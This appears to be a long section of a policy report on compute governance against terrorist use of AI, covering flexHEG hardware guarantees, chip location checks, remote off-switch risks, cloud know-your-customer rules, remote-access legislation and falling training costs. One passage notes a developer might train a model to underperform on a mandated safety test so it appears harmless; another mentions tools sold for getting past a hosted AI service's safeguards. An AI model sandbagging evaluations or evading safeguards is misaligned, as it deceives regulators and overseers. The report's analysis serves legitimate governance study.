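Location checks don't show what a chip is doing. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a hardware-enabled mechanism, flexHEG, that would show this. They name terrorists among the people it might stop, because it can keep a chip from running and so doesn't rely on deterrence.

The design adds two parts to an ordinary AI chip. One is a guarantee processor, a small separate computer through which all the chip's data and instructions would pass. The other is a sealed enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and a stricter version would permanently disable the chip.

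The guarantee processor could count the chip's calculations, sign the count and exchange it with the guarantee processors on other chips. Together they could prove a statement such as "this model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train" without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. An owner could choose to give such a proof to a regulator or customer.

The processor could also enforce rules. It could require a current licence to continue a training run above a certain size, restrict the chip to certain places, or stop training unless the model was given a standard test along the way. Petrie and colleagues admit that a developer might train a model to do badly on such a test so that it appeared harmless, and that nobody yet has a good way to prevent this.

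Another rule would have the guarantee processor encrypt a model's weights before they left the device, so that only approved devices could decrypt and run them, perhaps with certain safeguards always in place. A company could then run its model in a foreign data centre without letting the centre's owner copy it. This might be the proposal's most useful function against terrorists, because a thief who took the encrypted file could not run it on unapproved hardware.

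The rules would be programmable. The chip's owner might set them, or a group of governments might have to agree on each change. The guarantee processor could require an update every three months, for example, and stop the chip from working if the owner didn't install it.

Only some of the necessary technology existed when Petrie and colleagues published the design in April 2025. Nvidia's chips already offered confidential computing, which encrypts data while a chip is using it and can verify some facts about the software. It did not yet work across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would support this. Amazon was working on encrypting all traffic between its servers. The full device, with an open-source processor and an enclosure that could resist tampering by a state's engineers, had not been built. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version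 is feasible, but warn that early ones might have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules.

### What a terrorist group could still do

Location tracking and built-in limits work best when a chip is somewhere it shouldn't be or is running an unusually large computation. A small terrorist group could avoid both. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American cloud company's customers or an intermediary with links to China. The chip's location would be the same in either case, and the same again if a terrorist group rented it.

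A front company could also pass the checks. If it bought chips for an office in Kuala Lumpur and kept them there, it would not have diverted them. The Act's central test is whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, so it would miss a group operating in a country that is not on the list, and it wouldn't apply to chips that stay in the United States.

Chips already sold are also a problem. The world's stock of AI computing is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to ChinaTalk's estimate in Section 4. Many recent chips already contain the keys needed for location checks, so manufacturers could add the function with a firmware update, but only if the owner installed it. No update can add a guarantee processor or a sealed enclosure. Old chips also remain useful to a group that needs only a fixed capability, because a chip that can run the right model today will run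 it equally well in five years.

Small machines would also mostly escape these controls. The Act leaves out most consumer graphics cards, the hardware that the lone individual with $5,000 could afford. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG could govern only frontier AI. One of their simplest rules for smaller users would cap how many chips could work together, but the cap would probably have to be fairly high to avoid disrupting universities and ordinary businesses.

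Suppose every new chip had a working guarantee processor and training above 10²⁵ FLOP required a licence. At the useful speed assumed in Section 2, the small group's 120 chips would take almost seven years to reach that limit, so the group would never need a licence.

The organisation with $100 million, by contrast, could buy 4,000 chips at $25,000 each, but they would reach the limit in about ten weeks and then stop. To continue, it would have to apply for a licence under a false identity, defeat the enclosure or find enough older chips. The limit would be a real obstacle for as long as older chips remained scarce or inadequate for the job. But the organisation could avoid it by training a smaller model or using an existing one.

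Location checks would delay such a buyer mainly by making smuggled chips more expensive. By the formula in Section 3, even doubling the price would add only about seven months.

### The danger of an off switch

Neither the timing method nor the Chip Security Act requires a remote off switch, which attackers could seize control of (see Section 1). If a location check gives a wrong answer, it may lead to a report to BIS or a visit from an inspector, but the chip keeps working in the meantime.

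Some supporters want to go further and make chips require a licence to run. In 2025 Foster told Reuters he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules stopping chips from starting up without a proper export licence. In November 2026 he said he would introduce legislation in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced graphics processors. A mistake under such a system could shut down a lawful owner's computers, and whoever issued the licences could do so deliberately.

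Chinese officials have already accused Nvidia of building in such controls. They summoned the company's representatives in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) discusses their claim that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in the company's chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that adding them would be a bad idea.

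American critics compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read private communications. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group affiliated with the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, rejects the comparison. It argues that location checks don't expose a customer's data, and that companies would hold the location records and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This is a fair defence of the Act, but it would be less convincing for a system of operating licences, in which somebody outside the company decides whether its chips may run.

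Petrie and colleagues try to design against such abuse. They want the whole system to be open source so that anyone can inspect it, and they keep the mechanism that disables a chip separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Changing the rules might require approval from several governments, and owners could receive a guarantee that certain uses would always remain available. But if chips stop working unless they receive regular updates, whoever controls the updates could stop a great many chips at once, and so could hackers who blocked or corrupted an update. A terrorist group might prefer such an attack to anything it could do with its own chips.

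Terrorism is therefore a weak reason to build an off switch into every advanced chip, because the switch would affect millions of lawful users and do little about old, small or rented hardware. The proposal has a stronger case as a way for rival governments to verify an agreement on AI, which is how Petrie and colleagues mainly present it. Location checks are easier to justify because they cost little and do less damage if they fail, but they could still drive some foreign buyers away from American chips. Transformer suggests these buyers might turn to Huawei, whose chips the American government could not locate or switch off.

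## Identity checks on people who rent computing power

A group that wanted to train its own AI model would probably rent chips, and the controls in Sections 4 and 5 barely affect small renters. Some researchers and lawmakers want compute providers to identify their customers, much as banks must. Such checks could make a huge training run hard to hide but would rarely affect a small group. Nearly all the American rules now in force or before Congress concern foreign customers, above all Chinese companies. The checks that AI companies make on users of finished models are more relevant to what terrorists have actually done.

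### Why renting is easier to control than buying

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make providers verify the identity of anyone renting enough compute to train a frontier model. They point out that export controls are limited because once a chip has left the country, the exporting government can't take it back or control how the owner uses it, and a buyer can keep adding chips until it has a large cluster.

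A customer who rents computing power has it only while the contract runs. The provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut anyone off at any time. A government could therefore let a foreign university rent a few chips while stopping a military laboratory from renting thousands, and it could change the limit later. For this reason Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on Chinese customers, which they think would send business to providers that the United States can't supervise.

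They suggest applying the checks to customers who use about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models had reached that level. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into FLOP without looking at the customer's data. Providers would get warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks.

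If the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's level, and chips cost $2.50 an hour as in Section 2, the actors in this report would compare with it as follows:

| Customer | Compute for the whole budget | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual, $5,000 | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.01% |
| Small group, $500,000 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.4% |
| Group like Aum, $10 million | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29% |
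| Wealthy organisation, $100 million | 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 290% |

A group like Aum Shinrikyo could spend its whole $10 million without setting off the first warning. The wealthy organisation would set it off after spending about $17 million, possibly well before its final training run began, because experiments and failed attempts also count towards the total. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the final run.

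Egan and Heim acknowledge that their threshold would miss some less advanced models that already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons in 2023. They argue that a threshold low enough to catch every such model would overwhelm officials with reports and burden ordinary businesses. Their proposal also excludes inference, so it would not cover a group that rented chips to run a finished model.

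### What a provider would ask

A customer above the threshold would provide proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of its directors. It would also identify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company in practice or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would record their nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers and check the answers against government registers. It would also ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to rent any of it to others.

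The provider would then watch for changes in how customers used its compute. If a company said it wanted to run a finished model and its usage began to look like training, the provider would ask why. The provider would report some customers directly to the government, including anyone on a US sanctions list, anyone whose funding was unclear, and anyone asking for far more compute than the leading models required.

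Most of the other warning signs involve links to a country of concern, such as the location of board members or the destination of large data transfers. They would help to find a Chinese military laboratory behind a shell company. A terrorist group with an innocent-looking business and no foreign ties would show few of these signs, although it might struggle to explain the source of $50 million.

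### Four roles for compute providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give providers a larger part in regulation. They compare them with airlines, which governments require to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board. A compute provider could have four roles:

- As a securer, it protects its data centres and its customers' model weights against theft.
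- As a record keeper, it stores basic facts about who used how much compute.
- As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some of what they say about their work.
- As an enforcer, it refuses or withdraws service when a customer breaks the rules.

Of a provider's roles, security depends least on recognising a terrorist, because good protection works against thieves whoever they are. Records can help police after an attack even if nobody suspected anything beforehand, but only if the provider kept them for small customers too.

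To act as a verifier, a provider has to distinguish large-scale training from inference without reading customers' data. It can do this because the two use chips differently. Training a large model takes thousands of connected chips working together for weeks. They run at a steady, high rate and keep exchanging parameter adjustments over very fast connections. Inference usually runs on smaller groups of chips that work mostly independently. Their workload rises and falls with the number of users, and they continually send answers out of the data centre.

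The provider can see much of this without looking inside the customer's software. The order specifies the type and number of chips and the connections between them, the bill gives the hours, and the provider can measure network traffic. Heim and colleagues think this information is probably enough to classify the relevant work and estimate its compute. But they list as an unsolved problem how to make the methods robust against customers who deliberately disguise their work.

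None of these measurements shows what a model is for. A provider currently needs access to a customer's code and data to check what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A model for designing medicines and one for designing poisons could produce the same bill and the same network traffic. A terrorist group using one rented server to run a downloaded model would look like thousands of other small customers.

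### The rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024

The US government nearly introduced identity checks that would have covered such small customers if they were foreign. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign account holders, because hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement that providers report foreigners who trained powerful AI models. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule covering both requirements.

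The rule had no minimum purchase and covered even free trials. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and, if the customer was a company, identify its beneficial owners. They would have had to keep these records for two years after the account closed and make their foreign resellers carry out the same checks. Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts held by particular foreigners or by customers in particular countries.

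The requirement to report AI training had a much higher threshold. Biden's order set it at 10²⁶ FLOP on a single, very fast cluster until Commerce wrote its own technical definition. None of the actors in the table above could afford a run that large, so the identity checks would have been the only part of the rule likely to affect a terrorist group.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. This makes some sense because a customer's behaviour can reveal more than a passport does. But the exemption would have suited the biggest companies best, and a terrorist who did nothing unusual with the account might never have had to show identification.

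Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the cost and to possible conflicts with foreign privacy laws, and warned that customers would move to providers outside the United States. They also argued that serious criminals would use stolen or false identities, so most of the burden would fall on honest customers. This last objection matters most for terrorism, and the experience of banks, discussed below, partly supports it.

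The comment period ended in April 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but he left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, as IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A bill for voluntary reporting suggests that no compulsory scheme was working yet.

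Identity checks have instead entered American law as a condition of selling chips to China. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January requires buyers to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Those parties include people barred under the part of the export regulations that restricts sales to designated terrorists. As a result, a Chinese data centre with licensed Nvidia chips must screen its remote users, while an American provider with the same chips seems to have no general duty to verify its customers' identities.

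### The Remote Access Security Act

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the US Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia even if exporters were barred from shipping those chips to it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that such rentals might give China the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips, increasing its computing power by about 60 per cent.

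The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access, but would not itself ban anything. It defines remote access as use of a controlled item "by a foreign person through a network connection" from somewhere other than the item's location. Before regulating such use, the Secretary of Commerce would have to determine that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

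The Senate has a narrower bill of the same name. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the House text, and the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) differs from it in several ways that affect terrorism:

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
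| Type of service | Any network connection, including cloud services | Rented computing infrastructure only |
| Required risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

In the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner described the bill as covering people from the same four countries, but its text contains no such list. Under the House version, Commerce could restrict access for a group like ISWAP in Nigeria, while the Senate version would generally apply only if the group was working through a person or company from one of the four countries.

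However, the Senate bill names a danger closer to terrorism than anything in the House text. Its examples of serious risk include training a model that makes it much easier for a non-expert to build or use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

Neither version covers Americans, which is unsurprising because Congress is amending an export law. A domestic extremist in Ohio could rent chips from a company in Virginia, for any purpose, and neither version would apply. Both therefore leave out some of the people most likely to attack targets in the United States.

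IAPS has a different complaint about the Senate version, which is that it leaves out managed platforms. The Senate version covers "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent machines and install their own software. A customer could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider looks after the machines and the customer supplies the data and instructions, so IAPS recommends including these platforms. It also warns that the House version appears to cover finished software used over the internet, which would give Commerce power over access to AI models as well as chips.

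The Lobby lists referral to the Senate Banking Committee as the last recorded step for both bills, and wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* lists the same step for the Senate bill. Neither was law as of 9 December 2026. Congress could still pass the provisions as part of a larger bill, as its leaders were trying to do with the Chip Security Act.

### A rule aimed at large Chinese customers

The Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress, and its rule of 19 November 2026 (see Section 4) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from using data centres in third countries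 to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the chip rating from Section 4. It equals a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

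At the useful speed assumed in Section 2, 760 chips running for a year would perform just under 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit applies to a single data centre or several that work as one, so a provider can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

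The small group's 120 chips would be less than a sixth of the threshold. Even if it rented 1,000, the rule would apply only if the group's company, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in one of the listed countries. Staff who carry out the rule's ownership checks may notice other suspicious companies, but neither the threshold nor the list of countries is designed to catch terrorist groups.

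### What sanctions law already forbids

U.S. law on known terrorists is already about as strict as it can be. An executive order that President George W. Bush signed after the September 2001 attacks bars Americans and American companies from providing designated terrorists with money, goods or services. Renting out a chip and selling a chatbot subscription both count as services, and there is no minimum amount. The ban also covers companies that are at least half owned by designated people.

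A provider can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the customer was. Knowingly supporting a designated foreign terrorist organisation, the crime mentioned in Section 4, carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. These rules give providers a strong reason to check customers' names against the sanctions lists, but they don't specify how to verify that a name is real.

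Comparing customers' names with a sanctions list can miss people who are on it. In 2020 Amazon, which owns the largest cloud business, agreed to pay the US Treasury $134,523 over retail orders and other transactions involving sanctioned people and places. Its software had missed an address in "Krimea" because it searched for the usual spelling, "Crimea". Names transliterated from Arabic or Russian can have many legitimate spellings, and someone trying to avoid detection has good reason to use another name.

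The State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations cannot include domestic groups. To find members of those groups, or an attacker whom no government has identified, a provider would have to rely on customers' behaviour or a tip from the police.

### Resellers, front companies and stolen accounts

Anyone who buys computing capacity in bulk can rent it out again in smaller amounts. The original provider may know the reseller well but know little about the reseller's customers. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identity checks. Without such a duty, customers can avoid strict checks by renting from the reseller with the weakest ones.

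Foreign providers create a similar problem. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company discussed in Section 4 in connection with missing chips, is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. American companies own most of them, and only a minority contain AI chips. A government could realistically supervise that many sites, but nobody has a reliable count of the places that could house the small group's 120 chips.

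Front companies are harder to deal with because their paperwork may be genuine. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their real owners, which began in January 2024, would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. *Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, shows how easy it is to obtain a front company. The three posed as customers and sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none.

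A customer can also divide a large job among several accounts or providers so that each part stays below the threshold. Banks call this structuring. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch it, although competition law may limit what rivals can tell one another. One solution is a form of encryption that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Dividing a training run also makes it less efficient, because the chips lose the fast connections between them.

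A case from Nebraska shows how much computing power one person can get by deception. US prosecutors said that Charles Parks used several names, email addresses and companies of his own to open accounts with two cloud providers in 2021. He persuaded them to give him more capacity and more time to pay, and used over $3.5 million worth of computing without paying. He used it to mine less than $1 million in cryptocurrency, and pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2024. At the prices assumed in the table above, $3.5 million would buy 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about seven times what the small group could afford. The providers were slow to stop him even though they were losing money, so they might be slower with a customer who paid.

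Criminals can take over somebody else's account instead of opening their own. In January 2024 Ukrainian police, working with Europol, the EU's police agency, arrested a 29-year-old man suspected of running one of the largest known such schemes. According to the police, he had broken into 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of a large online retailer and used them to create over a million virtual computers (simulated machines that share physical hardware). He allegedly mined more than $2 million in cryptocurrency over about two years.

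In such a case the identity on file is genuine and belongs to the victim, so a more thorough check when the account was opened would not have helped. Most virtual computers have no AI chip, so a million of them provide less computing power for AI than one might expect. Egan and Heim point out that customers who want thousands of AI chips usually have to request them in advance and negotiate with sales staff. A hijacked account is therefore a poor way to obtain a frontier-scale cluster, but it could easily provide the one or two servers needed to run an existing model.

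### What the experience of banks suggests

Banks have checked customers for decades, partly to stop terrorist finance. Their experience shows how little identity alone reveals and what makes companies comply. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, banks filed far more reports, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. Compute providers would probably also need to see someone fined before they took a duty to check customers seriously.

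Identity checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect a compute scheme to be much cheaper because, with a high threshold, it would cover few customers. That argument would not hold for a scheme meant to find small terrorist groups, which would need a lower threshold.

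The attacks of 11 September 2001 show the limits of identity checks. The commission that investigated them found that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, about the same as the small group's budget. The hijackers opened American bank accounts in their own names, with their own passports. Congress tightened the rules soon afterwards, but stricter identity checks would mostly have confirmed that these men were who they said they were. Only two of the 19 hijackers were on a US watch list before the attacks, and officials had added them less than three weeks earlier.

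Most plots cost far less. Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment studied 40 jihadist cells in Europe for *The Financing of Jihadi Terrorist Cells in Europe* (2015). She found that about three-quarters of their plots cost under $10,000 and the cells relied heavily on ordinary income such as wages and savings. A bank has little chance of noticing payments like these, and a cloud provider would have the same trouble noticing a customer who rented a single server for a week.

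Bank records were much more useful after the 2001 attacks than before them, because investigators used them to trace the hijackers' money and contacts. Verified accounts could help similarly if police found that a plotter had rented chips. Identity checks also force groups to recruit intermediaries or use false papers, which takes time and creates witnesses. These benefits are real, but nobody has measured well enough how many attacks the checks prevent or how long they delay a competent group.

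### Identity checks on hosted models

In known cases, terrorists have mostly used AI through hosted chatbots, and the companies that run these chatbots have begun to ask some users for identification. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations that build products on certain advanced models to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document. Each document can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 OpenAI began giving verified users wider access to its models for cybersecurity work. Anthropic has barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other places it doesn't serve.

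Ordinary chatbot users face much lighter checks. Many services ask for little more than an email address or phone number, and since 2024 OpenAI has let people use a basic version of ChatGPT without an account. Requiring a passport from every user would exclude people who don't have one, and the stored copies would attract thieves. In 2025 a breach at a contractor for the messaging service Discord may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

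It is therefore sensible to reserve strict checks for the most dangerous abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest with their example of the virologist. Anyone could ask how vaccines work, but users would need a verified name and an employer with a suitable laboratory to get detailed help with a dangerous virus. Checking the employer as well as the name would be more useful than checking the name alone, because it would show that the user had a good reason to ask.

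Many of the attackers in Section 2 would have passed a simple identity check because they weren't on any list. A company learns more by also monitoring what the user does. If a user repeatedly asks about explosives, a verified name helps the company stop them from opening a new account after a ban, and gives the police a lead.

Boko Haram would have been harder to stop with identity checks. Contacts abroad helped with its accounts, so a company might have verified someone in another country with a clean record. The check would still have put that helper at risk of arrest, but Boko Haram's units could have switched to a product that accepted anonymous customers.

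Stolen credentials are also a problem for hosted AI services because, as with the hijacked cloud accounts, the only name on file is the victim's. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to get into its hosted AI service and had sold others access, along with tools for getting past its safeguards.

Governments may soon want to help set these checks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. According to IAPS, the letter didn't make clear whether using a model over the internet counted as an export, and Anthropic shut off access to both models in response. It restored access on 1 July. If Congress adopted the broad House definition of remote access, Commerce would have a clearer basis for such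 orders, including narrow ones requiring identity checks only for a particular dangerous ability. As written, though, the power would cover only foreign users, so an American asking the same questions would face only the checks that the company chose to make.

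## Training a capable model with fewer or scattered chips

Controls on buying, tracking and renting chips mostly exempt small amounts of computing power, partly because nobody can train a leading model with so little. But training a model to a given capability gets cheaper every year. By a mid-range estimate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today will cost $500,000, the small group's whole budget, in a little under four years. Developers have also begun to train models on machines scattered across the internet, which leaves no large cluster for an inspector to find. These scattered runs are still about a thousand times smaller than the largest known training run, and a small group would gain little from scattering its chips.

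### Why large developers meet new dangers first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how cheaper training spreads an ability from rich developers to poorer ones. Their model combines the two causes given in Section 1, better chips and better algorithms:

performance = A(H(money spent))

Over time, a dollar buys more computing operations (H), and each operation yields more performance (A). As a result, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect). The same budget also buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead too (the performance effect).

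Pilz and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI capability that nobody can achieve at first. As efficiency improves, a large investor achieves it, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By then the large investor has much better capabilities. Large investors therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and others reach them later.

Leading developers' advantage over a group with a fixed budget grows each year because they keep spending more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that each year chips perform 1.37 times as many operations per dollar, algorithms need about a third as many operations for the same result, and leading developers spend 3.5 times as much on training. Together, these trends make the leading developers' training runs effectively 14 times larger each year. A group with a fixed budget benefits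 only from the better chips and algorithms, which make its runs effectively about 4.1 times larger.

A group that needs only a fixed capability isn't competing with the leaders (see Section 1), so the widening gap matters little to it unless someone uses the leaders' better models for defence. Companies did this when they used Mythos to repair their software (see Section 3). But Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that a better model doesn't help defenders.

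They also point out that a developer may not notice a dangerous ability in its own model immediately. If testing takes a year to reveal it, defenders lose a year of the adaptation buffer while costs keep falling.

### Years until a capability becomes affordable

The formula in Section 3 assumed that costs fall tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. If they fall by any other factor r each year, a capability that costs C today costs C ÷ rᵗ after t years, and the wait becomes:

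years = log(C ÷ budget) ÷ log(r)

If the cost of training a model falls by a factor of four each year, a $100 million training run would cost about $100,000 after five years, because 4⁵ is 1,024. Costs have fallen nearly this fast before. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year.

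Researchers roughly agree on how fast hardware improves. Rahman's figure of 1.37 is close to the doubling every two years that Pilz and colleagues give for 2006 to 2021. Estimates for algorithms vary much more, though several are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, including one from Epoch AI and one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year.

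The remaining estimate, threefold a year, comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The paper tracks what users pay to run models and finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. The researchers arrive at threefold by limiting the comparison to open models, to remove the effects of competition, and dividing out cheaper hardware. Because this figure measures the price of running models, not training them, its agreement with the training estimates may be partly luck.

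Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low-end estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. This estimate covers gains from better training methods but leaves out much of what developers have gained from better data and from changing model size.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development. The paper tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability, and finds that this minimum fell about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. The result depends on subjective weights for the different levels. The figure also includes everything late developers learned from earlier ones. If a model was trained on a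 stronger model's answers, for example, the stronger model's compute isn't counted.

Combining the low, middle and high estimates with Rahman's figure for hardware gives these waits for a capability that costs $100 million today:

| Algorithmic progress a year | With hardware (r) | Group like Aum, $10 million | Small group, $500,000 | Lone individual, $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 2.2 | 2.9 years | 6.8 years | 12.6 years |
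| 3-fold (Rahman) | 4.1 | 1.6 years | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 82 | 0.5 years | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |

The faster costs fall, the shorter the delay a control can cause. A control that doubles the price of chips delays every group by about eleven months at the low rate of decline, six months at the middle rate and two months at the high one.

None of the estimates measures how quickly a newcomer with little money could reach a particular dangerous ability. They may overstate the pace for such a group. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, suggests that many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs and have helped big developers more than small ones. Leading companies have also stopped publishing many of their methods. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its 2023 report on GPT-4,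 which disclosed almost nothing about how the company trained the model.

The figures also leave out experiments and failed attempts, which a developer following others might need fewer of than a pioneer. Epoch AI looked for evidence of this in the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, by comparing the computing power they used for all research with the amount used for their final training runs. MiniMax's data fitted the idea but Z.ai's didn't, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

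A group can't make up for a small budget simply by training for many years. A run that starts today with today's chips and methods will fall behind one that starts later with better ones. Rahman uses a formula from earlier research for the longest run worth attempting:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in algorithms + growth in spending)

The growth rates here are natural logarithms, so threefold growth a year counts as about 1.1. At current rates, the limit on a training run is four and a half months. For a group whose budget doesn't grow, the limit would be about eight and a half months. If its run would take longer than that, the group would do better to start later.

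In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from the GPT-4 era, Heim said that limits on chips gain "a couple of more years" and that governments need defences for the time after that. Toner agrees. The interview's introduction included a guess that a home computer would be able to do training that had once needed a supercomputer in a decade or two. At the middle rate in the table, the lone individual would wait less time than that, seven years.

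### Adapting and copying other people's models

All these waits assume that a group trains a model from scratch. Adapting a model that somebody else has built would take much less computing power. Anyone with the model's weights can fine-tune it, which means continuing the training for a short time on examples of the desired behaviour.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report enough detail to compare the costs. They trained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, then fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked examples so that it could act as a chatbot. At the chip price and speed assumed in Section 2:

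| Stage | Training compute | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | About $830,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | About $11,000 |

The small group couldn't quite afford the original training but could afford the fine-tuning 45 times over. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters in the same way would cost about $1,200, which is within the lone individual's budget.

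Fine-tuning relies almost entirely on the original developer's spending. The Covenant model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, before fine-tuning and 67.4 per cent afterwards. The testers used slightly different methods each time, but the extra training changed the model's responses much more than its knowledge.

More intensive adaptation can add real ability, especially when a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on this later stage of training, with a smaller model. Results elsewhere have been mixed. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines across the internet to adapt QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised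 Training* that later tests suggested the adapted model, INTELLECT-2, performed slightly worse than the original. They add that the cause may be flaws in this kind of adaptation generally, rather than the scattered machines.

Distillation copies ability more directly. A developer asks a strong model (the teacher) many questions and trains a smaller model (the student) on its answers. The student learns from worked examples instead of finding the same patterns in raw text, so it needs less compute to do the teacher's work reasonably well.

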